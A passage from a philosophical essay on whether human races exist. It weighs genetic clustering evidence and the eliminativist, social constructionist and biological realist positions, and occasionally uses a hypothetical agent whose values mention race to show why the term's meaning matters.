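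The same five clusters appeared with the larger set of markers, except in two of the ten runs with K = 5, where the fifth cluster was the Surui of Brazil instead of the people of Oceania. With K = 6, the best-fitting run divided Native Americans into a northern and a southern group, while the other nine runs produced a cluster roughly like the Kalash one.

This reply answers Serre and Pääbo's small experiment but does not fully resolve their suspicion. Rosenberg and colleagues drew all their samples from the same 53 populations, so even their most evenly spread sample could not include anyone from places the collection had missed. Pritchard, who co-wrote the reply, notes in *Population structure* that the locations in this collection may exaggerate the gaps between continents. A 2017 study by Nina Hollfelder and colleagues sampled north-east Africa much more densely and found that almost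 every population there was a mixture of several clusters. Including more people from that region would make the change from African to Middle Eastern ancestry look more gradual.

### How large the jumps are

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured what the clusters correspond to. For pairs of populations in the same cluster or in neighbouring ones, they compared genetic distance with the length of the land route between them, and fitted this equation:

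FST = 0.0032 + 0.0049 × D + 0.0153 × B

D is the distance in thousands of kilometres. B is 1 if the journey crosses an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara, and 0 otherwise. Crossing a barrier therefore adds about as much genetic difference as travelling 3,100 kilometres without crossing one. These increases are the small jumps at geographic barriers that Hochman mentions, and they let STRUCTURE find the same regional clusters repeatedly.

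The jumps are modest, since distance alone accounted for 69% of the variation in FST between these pairs and adding the barriers raised this only to 73%. The equation also implies that populations in the same cluster can differ more than populations in different ones. The predicted FST is about 0.033 for two populations 6,000 kilometres apart with no barrier between them, but about 0.023 for two populations 1,000 kilometres apart on opposite sides of a barrier. An agent that put its boundary at the barrier would have a better reason than one that put it halfway along a smooth cline, but it would still treat some fairly similar populations differently and some less similar ones alike.

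Not every population fits the pattern. The Hazara of Pakistan and the Uygur of western China belong about equally to the Eurasian and East Asian clusters, and their genetic distance from other populations rises smoothly in both directions. The Kalash are unusually distant genetically from all other populations, including their neighbours. Rosenberg and colleagues left all three groups out when they fitted the equation.

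They concluded that human variation includes both clines and clusters, and that their evidence did not support any particular concept of biological race. Serre and Pääbo had already granted that a powerful program with enough markers could detect the tiny differences between continents. The two teams disagreed more about whether to emphasize clines or clusters than about the data.

### Clusters have dates

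Serre and Pääbo point out that the K source populations are theoretical. Sometimes they correspond roughly to ancient peoples, and the membership shares to how those peoples mixed. For example, many of the Maya in these studies have some European ancestry, probably because of Spanish migration to Central America. But a person with half their membership in each of two clusters may descend from two peoples who met, or from people who had always lived halfway along a cline, and we can't tell which from the shares alone.

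Full membership in one cluster also doesn't mean that a person's ancestors were an unmixed group. Since about 2010, geneticists have read DNA from large numbers of ancient skeletons and found mixture almost everywhere. The ancestors of Europeans, for example, include hunter-gatherers who dominated Europe 10,000 years ago, farmers who arrived from what is now Turkey around 8,000 years ago, and herders who came from the Russian steppe around 5,000 years ago. Many people who lived in Europe before the herders arrived don't cluster closely with any population alive today. According to *Population structure*, what we now call European ancestry did not exist in anything like its present form until about 5,000 years ago.

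A European cluster therefore depends on when the people sampled lived as well as where. Running STRUCTURE on Europeans from 9,000 years ago would produce different groups, and running it on Europeans a few thousand years from now probably would too. This is awkward for an agent that wants its race to continue and takes its race to be an ancestry cluster, because migration and intermarriage created that cluster fairly recently and could just as easily change it.

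Mathematical models suggest that everyone alive shares ancestors within the past few thousand years, so people in different clusters have overlapping sets of ancestors. People in the same cluster have ancestors who were spread over the world in much the same way at each point in time. This distribution differs between clusters. For example, more lines of a Norwegian's family tree lead back through northern Europe, and more lines of a Nigerian's lead back through West Africa. Further back in time, the distributions become very similar.

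### Smaller clusters

A newer method finds clusters using long stretches of DNA that two people share. Such stretches break up over the generations, so two people who share one usually have a fairly recent common ancestor. Stephen Leslie and colleagues (2015) used a program of this kind, fineSTRUCTURE, on 2,039 people from Britain and Northern Ireland whose four grandparents had all come from the same area. They found 17 clusters, which matched geography closely. Cornwall and Devon, neighbouring counties each only about 50 miles across, had separate clusters. Two clusters included people in both Scotland and Northern Ireland, probably because people have migrated in both directions since the seventeenth century.

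This weakens any argument that groups are races simply because they are genetic clusters. If that were enough, the Cornish would be a race, and so would many other groups that nobody has called one. Someone who thinks the five large clusters are races but the 17 British ones are not needs a reason that the clustering programs don't provide.

### Similarity, descent and race

One possible reason would be that the large clusters are the main branches of the human family tree. Maglo, Mersha and Martin (2016), in *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race*, argue that clustering can't show this, because it measures how similar people are, not how they are related by descent. A branch consists of an ancestral population and all its descendants. The smallest branch that contains every sub-Saharan African population also contains everyone else, since the rest of humanity descends from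 people who left Africa. So the African cluster at K = 5 is a group of genetically similar people but not a branch.

Clusters also match everyday racial categories only loosely. Most African Americans have both West African and European ancestry, in proportions that vary from person to person. Brazil's census has a separate category, *pardo*, for people of brown or mixed appearance, so someone who moved there from the United States might change racial category while their membership shares stayed the same. An agent that replaced races with clusters would have to decide how to handle mixed shares, and it would often treat people differently than it did under its original value.

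Even the word "ancestry" may suggest more than the method can show. The geneticist Graham Coop proposes that researchers describe a person as genetically similar to a particular set of British samples, for instance, rather than as having north-west European genetic ancestry. This wording is clumsier, but it doesn't imply that humanity consists of a fixed number of ancestral groups and their mixtures. Pritchard recommends a 2023 report by the US National Academies on how geneticists should describe populations, partly for its discussion of when to use "similarity" and when to use "ancestry". Commercial ancestry tests also can only estimate a customer's similarity to a reference group, as Kampourakis and Fux (2025) explain in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*.

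Pritchard considers ancestry more precise and more useful than race for most purposes in genetics. He makes an exception for research on how people's circumstances affect their health. How other people classify a person probably affects their neighbourhood, school funding, access to a doctor and exposure to discrimination more than their DNA does. For the same reason, the hospital that wants equal waiting times could not work out from membership shares which patients to compare.

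## Eliminativism: the case that there are no races

Eliminativists argue that there are no races, citing mismatches like the one between ancestry clusters and everyday racial categories. Most also make the separate claim that we should stop talking as if there were races. In *A Theory of Race*, the philosopher Joshua Glasgow argues that race is an illusion but that we still need something like race talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally Haslanger holds that races are real social groups but doubts that we should embrace them in the long run.

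Philosophers often approach the second claim by asking whether talking about races is like talking about witches. Wodak (2021), in *Of Witches and White Folks*, reports that most now think we should keep talking about race. The first claim has more support, at least where biology is concerned. In a survey that Hochman cites, 86% of US anthropologists disagreed that the human population can be divided into biological races. Other surveys have found that rejecting biological races is less common in Europe, and least common in Russia and China. But someone who rejects biological races need not be an eliminativist, and many of the same anthropologists thought that race exists as a social experience.

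### The mismatch argument

The usual case for the first claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In its ordinary meaning, "race" applies only to separate groups whose members inherit a biological nature that they share with one another and with nobody else.
2. No human groups are like that.
3. So there are no human races.

Clines and Lewontin's figures supply much of the evidence for the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Naomi Zack defends it by rejecting five possible bases for race. Essences fail because philosophers gave them up even for species, and racial theorists came to place all races within one species. Geography fails because people's bodies adapt gradually from place to place. Mutations in mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, can also show where someone's ancestors lived, but they don't correspond to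 particular skin colours or hair types. Physical traits shade into one another, and blood types vary independently of the visible ones. Genes pass on specific traits, not a general racial character. People who descend from the same population may share some genetic features, but these need not match the traits by which we recognise races. Zack concludes that everyday racial categories have no basis in physical science.

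Zack's argument by elimination works only if she rules out every possible basis for race. She tests each one separately, but some biological realists combine them, for example by defining races as groups that have a common ancestry and also look alike. Her conclusion is also limited to everyday racial categories, so biologists might still find races that nobody had noticed.

### Appiah's two routes to the conclusion

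Appiah (1994), in *Race, Culture, Identity*, tries to show that there are no races without relying on any one account of how words get their meaning. He begins with a descriptive theory of reference, on which a word is associated with a description and applies to whatever fits it. In the strictest version, everyone who understands the word "race" shares a list of beliefs about races, and a group is a race only if all of them are true of it. Eliminativism would then be easy to prove, since it would be enough to show that one of those beliefs is true of no group.

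Appiah doubts that there is a list of beliefs everyone must hold to understand the word "race". Someone who speaks of a Latino race with members of every skin colour still seems to understand the word, and so does Appiah's friend Georg, who puts full siblings in different races. Appiah therefore moves to a looser definition, in which a race is anything that fits a good number of the usual beliefs about races.

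To find out what those beliefs were, Appiah studies what educated Americans and Britons wrote. He argues that ordinary people in the nineteenth century came to treat "race" as a scientific term and left its exact meaning to experts. One of his main examples is Thomas Jefferson, who wanted to end slavery but was certain that free black and white people could not live under the same government. Jefferson's reasons included differences he claimed to see in skin colour, sweat, courage, reasoning and poetry. Appiah finds that writers from Jefferson to the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold expected a race to have an inner nature that explained its members' minds as well as their looks. No human group fits that description. The more modest idea that races are simply biological groups fails because too many groupings fit it. Biologists can divide people in many ways, none of which is important for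 most purposes.

Appiah then tries a causal theory of reference. On this theory, a word refers to whatever best explains why people use it as they do, even if they are badly wrong about it. The chemist Humphry Davy knew nothing of protons, but most of the substances he called acids were proton donors, so he was still talking about acids. Descartes wrote of "animal spirits" in the nerves, but nothing there behaves as he thought they did, so the term did not refer to anything. Appiah sets three conditions for saying that a mistaken speaker was referring to a thing: the thing must exist, some of what the speaker believed must be roughly true of it, and nothing else may fit equally well.

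Appiah considers two candidates for what "race" refers to. If it refers to populations that have long married mostly among themselves, the Amish might be a race, but no large social group in the United States would be. If it refers to groups defined by skin colour, hair and build, many Americans of mixed descent belong to none of them, although American racial categories cover almost everybody. Appiah imagines Joe, a white-skinned, blue-eyed boy in late nineteenth-century North Carolina, where officials are dividing everyone into white and coloured. Joe has a brown-skinned grandmother, so local rules classify him as coloured despite his appearance.

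Appiah concludes that neither candidate matches the groups Americans call races or would explain much about social life. This proves less than the descriptive half of his argument, because he admits that the word could refer to some biological groups and has no objection to geneticists using it for populations. He also considers only biological candidates here. If groups created by American law and custom best explain how Americans use the word, a causal theory might count those groups as races. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his argument raise the related question of which usage we are trying to explain. Appiah later accepted that racial labels mark real social identities, though he still thinks those identities rest on a false belief about biology.

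### Whales and witches

The first premise of the mismatch argument relies on a descriptive theory of reference. People once believed that whales were fish, but nobody concluded that there were no whales when zoologists found that they were mammals. People did conclude that there were no witches once they stopped believing that anyone had the supernatural powers attributed to witches. Both words were associated with false beliefs, so we can't tell from false beliefs alone whether a word applies to anything.

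The history of science has a similar pair in "atom" and "phlogiston". Hochman (2019), in *Race and Reference*, points out that scientists kept the word "atom" even though early descriptions of atoms were badly wrong. They dropped "phlogiston", the name of a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, after Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen. A descriptive theory correctly implies that "phlogiston" never referred to anything, but it wrongly implies the same about "atom". A causal theory allows that "atom" referred to atoms all along, but it also implies that "phlogiston" was a name for oxygen, since oxygen was responsible for what chemists were trying to explain.

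Experiments have not shown that either theory is correct in general. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports tests in which people's use of one such term showed both descriptive and causal elements, and argues that no single theory is likely to fit every term of this kind. We therefore can't find out whether there are races by finding the correct theory of reference and applying it.

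Hochman applies both theories to race to show how much depends on the choice between them. European writers began to classify races after travellers reported how people differed around the world. Those differences are real, and some are between populations that geneticists can tell apart. On a causal theory, "race" can therefore refer to such populations, and races exist.

For the descriptive theory, Hochman takes his description from Immanuel Kant, who gave "race" its first stable scientific definition in the 1770s. In modern terms, Kant's races would be major groups within a species that formed through reproductive isolation and in which membership is inherited. The nearest category in biology is the subspecies. Biologists often recognise subspecies only where FST is at least 0.25, and estimates for humans are between about 0.05 and 0.15. Chimpanzees have subspecies by this standard. Hochman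 admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but humans are well below it, so on this theory there are no races.

Some groupings still make sense after we correct the false belief about them. The animals that sailors called whales have much in common that the sailors never knew about. But nothing sets the women hanged as witches apart from their neighbours except the accusation and what followed from it. Race falls somewhere between the two. Nearly all the people whom Americans call black have some recent African ancestry, so the category isn't arbitrary in the way that "witch" was. But Appiah cites an estimate that at least 5% of white Americans also have African roots, and nothing in anyone's DNA marks the point at which a person stops being white and becomes black.

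Ludwig (2015), in *Against the New Metaphysics of Race*, reaches a similar conclusion using two other animal examples, tigers and unicorns. Tigers exist, even though people were wrong to believe that they share an essence. Renaissance collectors displayed narwhal horns as unicorn horns, but it would be misleading to say that unicorns exist because narwhals do. Ludwig thinks that identifying races with genetic clusters would change the meaning of "race" more than modern biology changed the meaning of "tiger", but less than using "unicorn" to refer to narwhals would change the meaning of "unicorn".

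In such uncertain cases, Hochman thinks scientists have a strong reason to drop a category if keeping it would require a radically new definition, the new definition makes the category trivial, and a successful theory already supplies another term. Dobzhansky's definition of races as populations with different allele frequencies meets all three conditions, because it abandons the idea of major divisions, it applies to neighbouring villages, and geneticists already have the word "population". This is a good reason to reject Dobzhansky's definition, but Hochman does not extend the argument to every form of biological realism. Spencer, for example, applies the word "race" only to the five clusters at K = 5.

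Social constructionists have another reply to the mismatch argument. Haslanger, in *Language, Politics and "The Folk"*, suggests treating "race" as a word whose reference ordinary use has fixed, but whose content we still have to discover. We might then find that races were social groups all along, as we found that whales were mammals. *Race and the Problem of Empty Concept Dependency* acknowledges that this reply can be made against the usual arguments for eliminativism, because those arguments start from a description. Its own argument starts from the groups that people call races, since eliminativists and constructionists largely agree that societies created those groups.

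### Racialised groups

Hochman agrees that these groups exist but denies that they are races. He calls them racialised groups, meaning groups that people have mistaken for biological races. On his view, black Americans are a real group with a real history, but they are not a race.

This lets Hochman keep most of what critics fear eliminativism would take away. Some American conservatives argue that because there are no races, the state has no racial injustice to correct. Hochman replies that racism harms racialised groups, so affirmative action and reparations can be directed at those groups. Doctors can still study why black American women give birth prematurely more often than others, including whether racism is a cause. *Race and Racialized Populations*, which defends the same view, adds that doctors may miss important biological differences between populations if they mistake racialised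 groups for races.

Identity is harder to preserve. Glasgow once objected that people who care about being black would have to see themselves as members of a group founded on an error, which would make their identity partly fraudulent. The philosopher Lawrence Blum answered that the fraud lies in the beliefs others used to justify mistreating the group, and that its members can be proud of how they responded without sharing those beliefs. In Hochman's terms, Black pride is pride in a racialised group. That seems a fair answer for identities built on a shared history, but it offers less to someone whose pride rests on a supposed biological inheritance.

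Hochman also has to explain why racialised groups are not races of a social kind. The philosopher Ásta holds that race is a status that other people confer on us. Hochman objects that, by the same reasoning, the women hanged for witchcraft really were witches, since their neighbours conferred that status on them. He contrasts race with money, which becomes valuable when enough people agree that it is. Treating a group as a race never gave it the biological nature people thought it had. A constructionist could reply that "race", unlike "witch", has come to name the status itself.

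His other reason is practical. Most nonspecialists still understand race as biological, so they are likely to misunderstand a scholar who uses the word for a social group. He also cites a 2010 study by Julie Shulman and Glasgow, in which people who believed in races were more likely to have racist attitudes than people who did not, whether or not they thought of race as biological. The study found only a correlation, so persuading people that there are no races might not make them less racist. Racist attitudes may lead some people to believe in races.

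### Whether successful measurement shows that races exist

Social scientists routinely count the members of different races and compare their incomes or health. If there are no races, the success of this research may seem puzzling. *Measurement, Race, and Anti-Realism* (2026) finds that philosophical accounts of race as real implicitly assume that race must be real because researchers measure racial populations successfully.

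The measurements may be less successful than this suggests. Appiah quotes a magazine report that, in the early 1970s, 34% of people who took part in a US census survey in two consecutive years changed racial group from one year to the next. The figure is old and second-hand, and changes in how the survey was conducted might explain part of it, but recorded height would change for far fewer people.

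It is also unclear whether something must exist to be measured successfully. Psychologists disagree about this for mental attributes. Denny Borsboom and colleagues have argued that a test cannot be valid unless the attribute it is meant to measure is real, while Michael Kane thinks that talk of truth in testing is often hollow. In *Measuring the non-existent*, Zhao proposes that we first check whether a measurement works in practice and ask later whether the thing measured exists.

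Eliminativists don't have to go that far, because they can say that the researchers are measuring something else. A historian could count the people whom a town convicted of witchcraft, and find that most were women and that conviction strongly predicted an early death. The count would be accurate and the prediction reliable, even though the town had no witches. Similarly, a census can count members of racialised groups, and how people treat those groups can explain why the results predict income or health. The success of the measurements is therefore evidence that some groups exist, but not that those groups are races.

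### Whether the dispute is only about words

By this point the two sides agree on nearly all the facts, and Ludwig argues that the remaining dispute is verbal. He lists eight meanings that philosophers and scientists have given to "race". Races exist if the word means genetic clusters at K = 5, but not if it means human subspecies or groups with inner essences. Biological evidence can't determine which meaning to choose, and Ludwig thinks theories of reference can't either. Each side could accept the other's claims as true, given what the other means by "race".

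Ludwig compares this to an argument about what "the language of Belize" is. One person says English, because it is the official language. Another says Belize Kriol, because people use it as a common language in much of the country. A third says Spanish, because it has become the most common native language. They could agree on every fact about who speaks what and still disagree about which one is "the language of Belize". He thinks philosophers should instead debate openly which ways of classifying people are useful or harmful.

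Hochman's *In Defense of the Metaphysics of Race* (2017) replies that Ludwig is attacking a position few people hold, because most philosophers who study whether races exist already accept that "race" has more than one meaning, or that it refers to different groups in different places. Hochman also argues that Ludwig has shown only that there are many proposed meanings, not that they are all equally acceptable, since some might turn out to be too weak or too far from what anyone meant. He also thinks some disputes about words are worth having, because how people use a word like "race" affects medicine and public policy.

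Ludwig seems right that the remaining disagreement is mostly about words, but it still matters to someone whose values mention race. Suppose Ada has promised to learn the language of Belize. She can agree with Ludwig that the phrase has no single correct meaning, but she still has to decide which textbook to buy. An agent that weights people by race has the same problem. It can accept that "race" has eight meanings, but it must decide which meaning, if any, its utility function uses before it can compare two outcomes.

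## Social constructionism: the case that races are made by societies

Social constructionists think that races are real in the way that castes are. Hazlett gives India as an example in *The Metaphysics of Race*. Dalits and Brahmins need not differ biologically, and a visitor might see no difference between them. But there really are Dalits, because a whole society long used the distinction to decide who could do which work and mix with whom. The castes could have been different, or might never have existed, and constructionists think the same is true of races.

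Mallon (2004), in *Passing, Traveling and Reality*, notes that some people use the slogan "race is a social construct" only to deny that races are robust biological kinds. An eliminativist could accept this weaker claim. Constructionists in the stronger sense also hold that races exist.

Governments disagree over whether race is a social construct. In March 2025, a US executive order criticised the Smithsonian, the national museum network, for an exhibition that presented race as a social construct and not a biological reality. New York City's first racial equity plan states that "Race has no biological basis; it is a social construct", according to UnHerd's *New York City declares that race is a social construct* (2026).

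### Kings, slaves and witches

Haslanger replied to the mismatch argument that races might turn out to be social groups, much as whales turned out to be mammals. One objection is that moving from biology to society is too large a change for the same word still to apply. Haslanger (2019) answers in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* with the example of monarchs. People once believed that God gave royal families their right to rule. When they later explained monarchy by social arrangements instead, they did not conclude that kings had never existed. Similarly, Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they could not reason well enough to run their own lives. Nobody is a slave by nature, but many people have been slaves because laws and customs allowed others to own them.

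Hochman's example of witches supports the opposite conclusion. But a charge of witchcraft has little force once nobody believes in witches, whereas a king could still collect taxes from people who doubted his divine right. Haslanger thinks race is like monarchy in this respect. In her view, false beliefs about racial natures helped to create the racial hierarchy but now do little to maintain it. To explain racial gaps in education, for example, she cites segregated housing, schools that depend on local property taxes, unequal wealth, the cost of university and discrimination in hiring. Most of these would remain even if every American learned that racial essences do not exist.

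This is a good reason to think that more than a false belief is involved, but a weaker reason to call the groups races, because Hochman can give the same explanation in terms of racialised groups. Haslanger accepts that the choice of word is partly practical. She points out that new terms rarely catch on, and that people find it hard to give up an identity without another to replace it. In an earlier paper she said she would use a different word if somebody else was determined to have "race".

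### Haslanger's definition

That paper, Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks what a concept of race should do for people who want to end racial injustice, which is a different question from what most speakers mean by the word. Haslanger wanted a concept that would pick out the groups that the injustice affects. On her definition, races are racialised groups, and a group is racialised in a particular context, such as the present-day United States, if its members are all and only the people who meet three conditions:

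1. Others observe or imagine them to have bodily features that people in that context take as evidence of ancestry from a certain region or regions.
2. The background ideology of that context treats these features as a sign that they belong in certain social positions, which are in fact subordinate or privileged.
3. Meeting the first two conditions plays, or would play, a role in their systematic subordination or privilege there, along at least one dimension.

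Martin Luther King, for example, was Black on this definition because Americans took his appearance as a sign of recent African ancestry, and this put him in a subordinate position in American society. White people are also a race, since the same system privileges them.

The words "observe or imagine" mean that a person's actual ancestry does not decide their race. Haslanger accepts that someone with African ancestry who passes as white is not a member of the Black race on her definition. The relevant features include not only skin colour but also hair, build and the shape of the eyes, nose and lips.

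According to the ideology in the second condition, the features may justify the treatment either in themselves or as signs of something else, such as a lack of intelligence. Appiah's extrinsic racist holds beliefs of the latter kind, but the definition does not require anyone to hold them.

The third condition connects the ideology with what happens to people. A person can meet it without being worse off overall, as a rich Black surgeon does if the police treat him worse because of how he looks. The words "would play" cover people who live elsewhere. Haslanger's example is a Hmong woman in Laos who has never heard the word "Asian". She is Asian relative to the United States because of how Americans would see and treat her if she went there.

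If white people are by definition privileged, it may seem circular to say that they do better at school because they are white. Haslanger replies that the claim could be false, since a privileged group could do well at school for some other reason. But she admits that the claim is far from a complete explanation until someone shows how the privilege leads to the results.

### Culture and conferral

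The philosopher Chike Jeffers agrees that today's main races emerged under white domination, but he argues in *Cultural Constructionism* that a purely political account of race misses the importance of culture. He thinks shared ways of life help to make races, along with hierarchy, so races could continue to exist after racism ends.

Jeffers draws on Du Bois. Jeffers's *What Counts as a Collective Gift?* explains that Du Bois wanted African Americans to preserve their distinctiveness as members of the Black race so that they could take part in an exchange in which each race advances civilisation by its own contribution. Appiah and the philosopher Tommie Shelby have criticised this position as racial essentialism. A cultural constructionist can avoid part of that charge by saying that the distinctive contributions came from history, not from an inherited nature.

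Haslanger's main objection to the cultural account is that many races don't share a culture. Americans count Hmong, Japanese, Khmer and Korean people as Asian, though these groups have different languages and customs, and some have long-standing conflicts with each other. She grants that Asian Americans may have developed a common culture because others treated them as one group. But a Hmong woman in Laos does not share that culture, and Haslanger still counts her as Asian. This is a serious problem for the view that culture alone makes a race, but less so for the view that culture and politics both contribute.

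Ásta's version requires neither a shared culture nor a lasting hierarchy. She compares social categories with the calls of a baseball umpire. The umpire tries to judge where the ball went, but the pitch is a strike because the umpire calls it one. In the same way, the people around someone may try to detect her ancestry from her appearance, and they give her a racial status by treating her according to their judgment. The status consists of what she can and can't do in that setting. She has it even if they are wrong about her ancestry, just as a pitch wrongly called a strike is still a strike.

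These differences are one reason Hochman argued in 2022 that social constructionism only appears to be the dominant view. Alves Neto (2025) reports in *What is social constructionism about race?* that Hochman found constructionists do not share a single position and do not even all reject biological realism, making the label almost useless. Alves Neto replies that constructionism is an investigative practice, and that we should look at what constructionists do as well as what they claim. He thinks this explains why it is still an alternative to biological realism and why the label is still useful.

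That may be enough to justify the name of a research tradition, but a practice of investigation does not determine who belongs to which race. To decide whether a particular person is Black, we need one of the specific accounts, and these can give different answers.

### Crossing a border

Suppose Ada has one Black and one white parent. The United States has relied on a rule of hypodescent, under which a child takes whichever of the parents' races has lower social status, so Americans would usually class her as Black. Haslanger describes several other rules. In Hawaii, at least before it became a state, Ada would have belonged fully to both parents' races. Some societies would put her in a separate group, which might rank above, below or between those of her parents. In parts of Latin America, where people say that "money whitens", her race would also depend on her education and income.

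Root sums up such differences, including the one between the United States and Brazil, by saying that race does not travel. Suppose Ada moves from Chicago to Brazil and Brazilians classify her differently. If races are biological groups, at least one country's classification of her must be mistaken. A constructionist can say that both are correct under their own country's categories.

Brazil is also a problem for Haslanger's definition. Suppose Ada becomes a successful lawyer there and people begin to treat her as white. If her appearance no longer puts her in a subordinate position, she fails the third condition for belonging to the subordinate race. But she also fails the first condition for being white, since Brazilians do not take her features as evidence of purely European ancestry. The definition therefore gives her no race. Haslanger noticed this problem in 2000 and suggested changing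 the second condition so that bodily features mark people in combination with factors such as education and income. By 2019 she had limited the main definition to the United States.

The change lets the definition cover Brazil, but it makes race harder to distinguish from class. The sociologist F. James Davis, whom Haslanger quotes, says that the Latin American systems he describes are actually class systems, in which lifestyle matters much more than ancestry or physical traits.

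Versions of constructionism differ on whether a person's race changes at the border. Haslanger's definition is relative to a context and includes people who would be subordinated if they were there. Ada therefore remains Black relative to the United States while she is in Brazil, just as a 19-year-old is below the American drinking age wherever she is. She has a different race relative to Brazil, or none, and this was already true before she left Chicago. On this view, a person can have several races at once, each relative to a different place, and moving only changes which classification affects her life. On Ásta's account, by contrast, Ada's race can change when she arrives, because different people are now conferring her status.

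### Changing over time

Societies also change their classifications. Haslanger gives the Irish, Italians and Germans as examples of groups that were once racialised in the United States but no longer are. An Irish American in the nineteenth century could therefore belong to an Irish race, while his great-granddaughter is white, even if all her ancestors came from Ireland. Haslanger also suggests that people of Arab descent, whom Americans used to count as white, are now arguably becoming a non-white group.

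The rules for children of mixed descent have changed too. The writer Daniel Brook told Chapter 16, a publication of Humanities Tennessee, that the "Creoles of color" in New Orleans and the "Browns" of Charleston understood race as continual mixing, with each generation more mixed than the last. He said this now sounds odd to Americans, although people in Brazil and Colombia have long accepted it. The rules also differ between groups within the present-day United States. Haslanger notes that someone with one Asian great-grandparent and seven white ones may count as white with an Asian heritage, whereas the rule of hypodescent historically classified a person with one Black great-grandparent as Black.

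Races could depend entirely on what societies do and still last for centuries, without people being able to change them whenever they like. Brewer (2025), in *Race as a Regulatory Kind*, argues that official procedures keep racial categories stable. An institution builds an existing social distinction into its forms and records, and the results then seem to confirm that the distinction was there all along. One person who stops believing in a category does little to disrupt this process.

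### When the hierarchy ends

On Haslanger's account, a race exists only as long as its members' supposed ancestry affects their place in a hierarchy. If that hierarchy disappeared, there would be no more Black people or white people in her sense, though people's ancestry and appearance would not have changed. She would call the remaining groups ethnicities. Equal incomes alone would not end the hierarchy, because subordination along any dimension is enough to sustain it. If Black and white Americans earned the same but courts still punished Black defendants more harshly for being Black, both races would still exist.

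Charles Mills (1998), in *Blackness Visible*, describes a case that tests this consequence. He imagines a "horizontal" racial system, in which people belong to races that differ in looks and descent, but race has no link, past or present, with political power, wealth or cultural influence. He contrasts it with a "vertical" system, in which race does have such links. Mills's description of the horizontal system makes sense, which suggests that the ordinary idea of race does not include hierarchy. Haslanger could agree, because her definition was not meant to capture the ordinary idea. She would say that the horizontal system contains groups worth naming, but not the injustice she needed a concept to identify.

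Haslanger and Jeffers also disagree about what we should hope for. In a passage Haslanger quotes, Jeffers calls it a "coherent and admirable goal" for racial groups to persist as equals, influencing one another while remaining relatively distinct. Haslanger worries about cultures that restrict membership by ancestry and appearance. People can marry into many cultural groups, convert or immigrate, but a racial test excludes some of them because of how they look. It also puts pressure on those who look right to behave as expected. She adds that living in a family that is both Black and white, and both Jewish and Christian, may influence her too much on this question.

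On Haslanger's account, someone who wants a race to continue would therefore also be hoping for the hierarchy to continue, but on Jeffers's account they could want the race to continue without the hierarchy.

### The babies on the island

If social practices make races, it seems nobody could be Black or Asian without those practices. Glasgow illustrates how odd this sounds with a thought experiment in which a plague kills everyone except a few babies of varied ancestry, whom machines keep alive on a remote island. They grow up knowing nothing about racism and never organise their lives around skin colour or descent. Glasgow argues that constructionists must say an Asian baby stops being Asian when the last adult dies, and that this is plainly false.

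Korman (2024), in *A framework for the metaphysics of race*, replies that constructionists need not say this. A constructionist may hold only that social treatment is what makes a group a race. To reach Glasgow's conclusion from there takes several steps:

1. After the plague nobody treats Asians as a race, so the group is no longer a race.
2. If the group is no longer a race, it no longer exists.
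3. If the group no longer exists, none of the babies is Asian.

The second step assumes that a race can't stop being a race without ceasing to exist. Many constructionists reject this in the case of the Irish, who remained a group after Americans stopped racialising them. The group we call Asian might likewise have existed for thousands of years, become a race about five hundred years ago, and stopped being one after the plague.

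The third step assumes that someone can be Asian only while there is a group of Asians to belong to. Korman suggests that it may be enough to have belonged to the group once, as the babies did when they were born. Their own children never belonged to it, so he extends the rule to anyone whose ancestors did. The extended rule seems to imply that everybody is Black, since all humans have African ancestors. He replies that if racialisation brought the Black race into existence, our distant African ancestors lived too early to belong to it.

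Korman's simpler answer is that being Asian has always been a matter of having certain ancestors and physical features. On this view, social treatment made people with those features a group and made that group a race, but a baby can have the features without any social treatment. Haslanger's definition may allow another reply. It covers people who would be subordinated or privileged in a given context, so the babies could still be Asian relative to the United States before the plague, though they have no race relative to the island.

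The objection therefore succeeds only against constructionists who explain everything about race by social treatment, including what makes an individual Asian. They have to accept that none of the babies is Asian, and some may be willing to. The others can avoid Glasgow's conclusion, but if they adopt Korman's simpler answer, they concede that when we call a baby Asian, we are talking about her looks and ancestry, and many biological realists think that races consist of nothing more.

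## Biological realism: the case that some races are biological groups

Most biological realists today reject racial essences, unlike the racialists Appiah describes. They claim only that some human groups have enough of a biological basis to count as races, even if their members share little beyond descent and perhaps appearance.

Biological realists disagree about which groups are races. The main proposals identify races with subspecies, with branches of the human family tree, with groups that share both looks and ancestry, or with the five ancestry clusters at K = 5.

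### Subspecies and branches

Zoologists often use "race" as another word for subspecies. The biologist Alan Templeton has tested humans against two definitions of a subspecies, both of which chimpanzees meet. Humans do not reach the first, the FST threshold that Hochman relies on. The second requires the groups to be separate lineages, which split and then stayed apart. If Europeans and East Asians were separate lineages, Turks and Portuguese should be about equally distant genetically from the Japanese. Templeton found that human populations do not fit this pattern, because neighbouring peoples have kept having children together.

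The philosopher Robin Andreasen proposed in 1998 that races are branches of the human family tree. She relied on trees that the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues had built from allele frequencies. Those trees put north-east Asians closer to Europeans than to south-east Asians, so no branch matches the group Americans call Asians. Andreasen accepts this because she thinks science can correct ordinary beliefs about which races exist. A more serious problem is that a tree cannot represent populations that mix after they split, and ancient DNA shows mixture almost everywhere. Andreasen herself thought that races had once existed but were disappearing.

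Philip Kitcher's 1999 version requires only that a group's members have children mostly with one another and differ somewhat from outsiders in inherited traits, so it does not need a tree. The barrier to having children with outsiders can be social. Marriages between black and white Americans were rare, so segregation could keep two biological groups apart within one city. On this view, a race ends when enough of its members marry out, even if everyone still classifies their children as members of it. By 2007 Kitcher had come to think that whether we should divide people into races depends on what the division is for.

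### Hardimon's minimal races

The philosopher Michael Hardimon starts from the ordinary idea of race and removes everything he considers inessential. In *Is Race (Minimally) Biologically real?*, Kalewold (2025) quotes his definition of a minimal race as a group of people that differs from other groups in its pattern of visible physical features, has members who share an ancestry peculiar to the group, and comes from a distinctive geographic location. Hardimon claims nothing about intelligence or character. He thinks minimal races are biologically real because genes produce the features, because the clusters at K = 5 correspond to the groups, and because features such as skin colour are almost certainly adaptations to climate.

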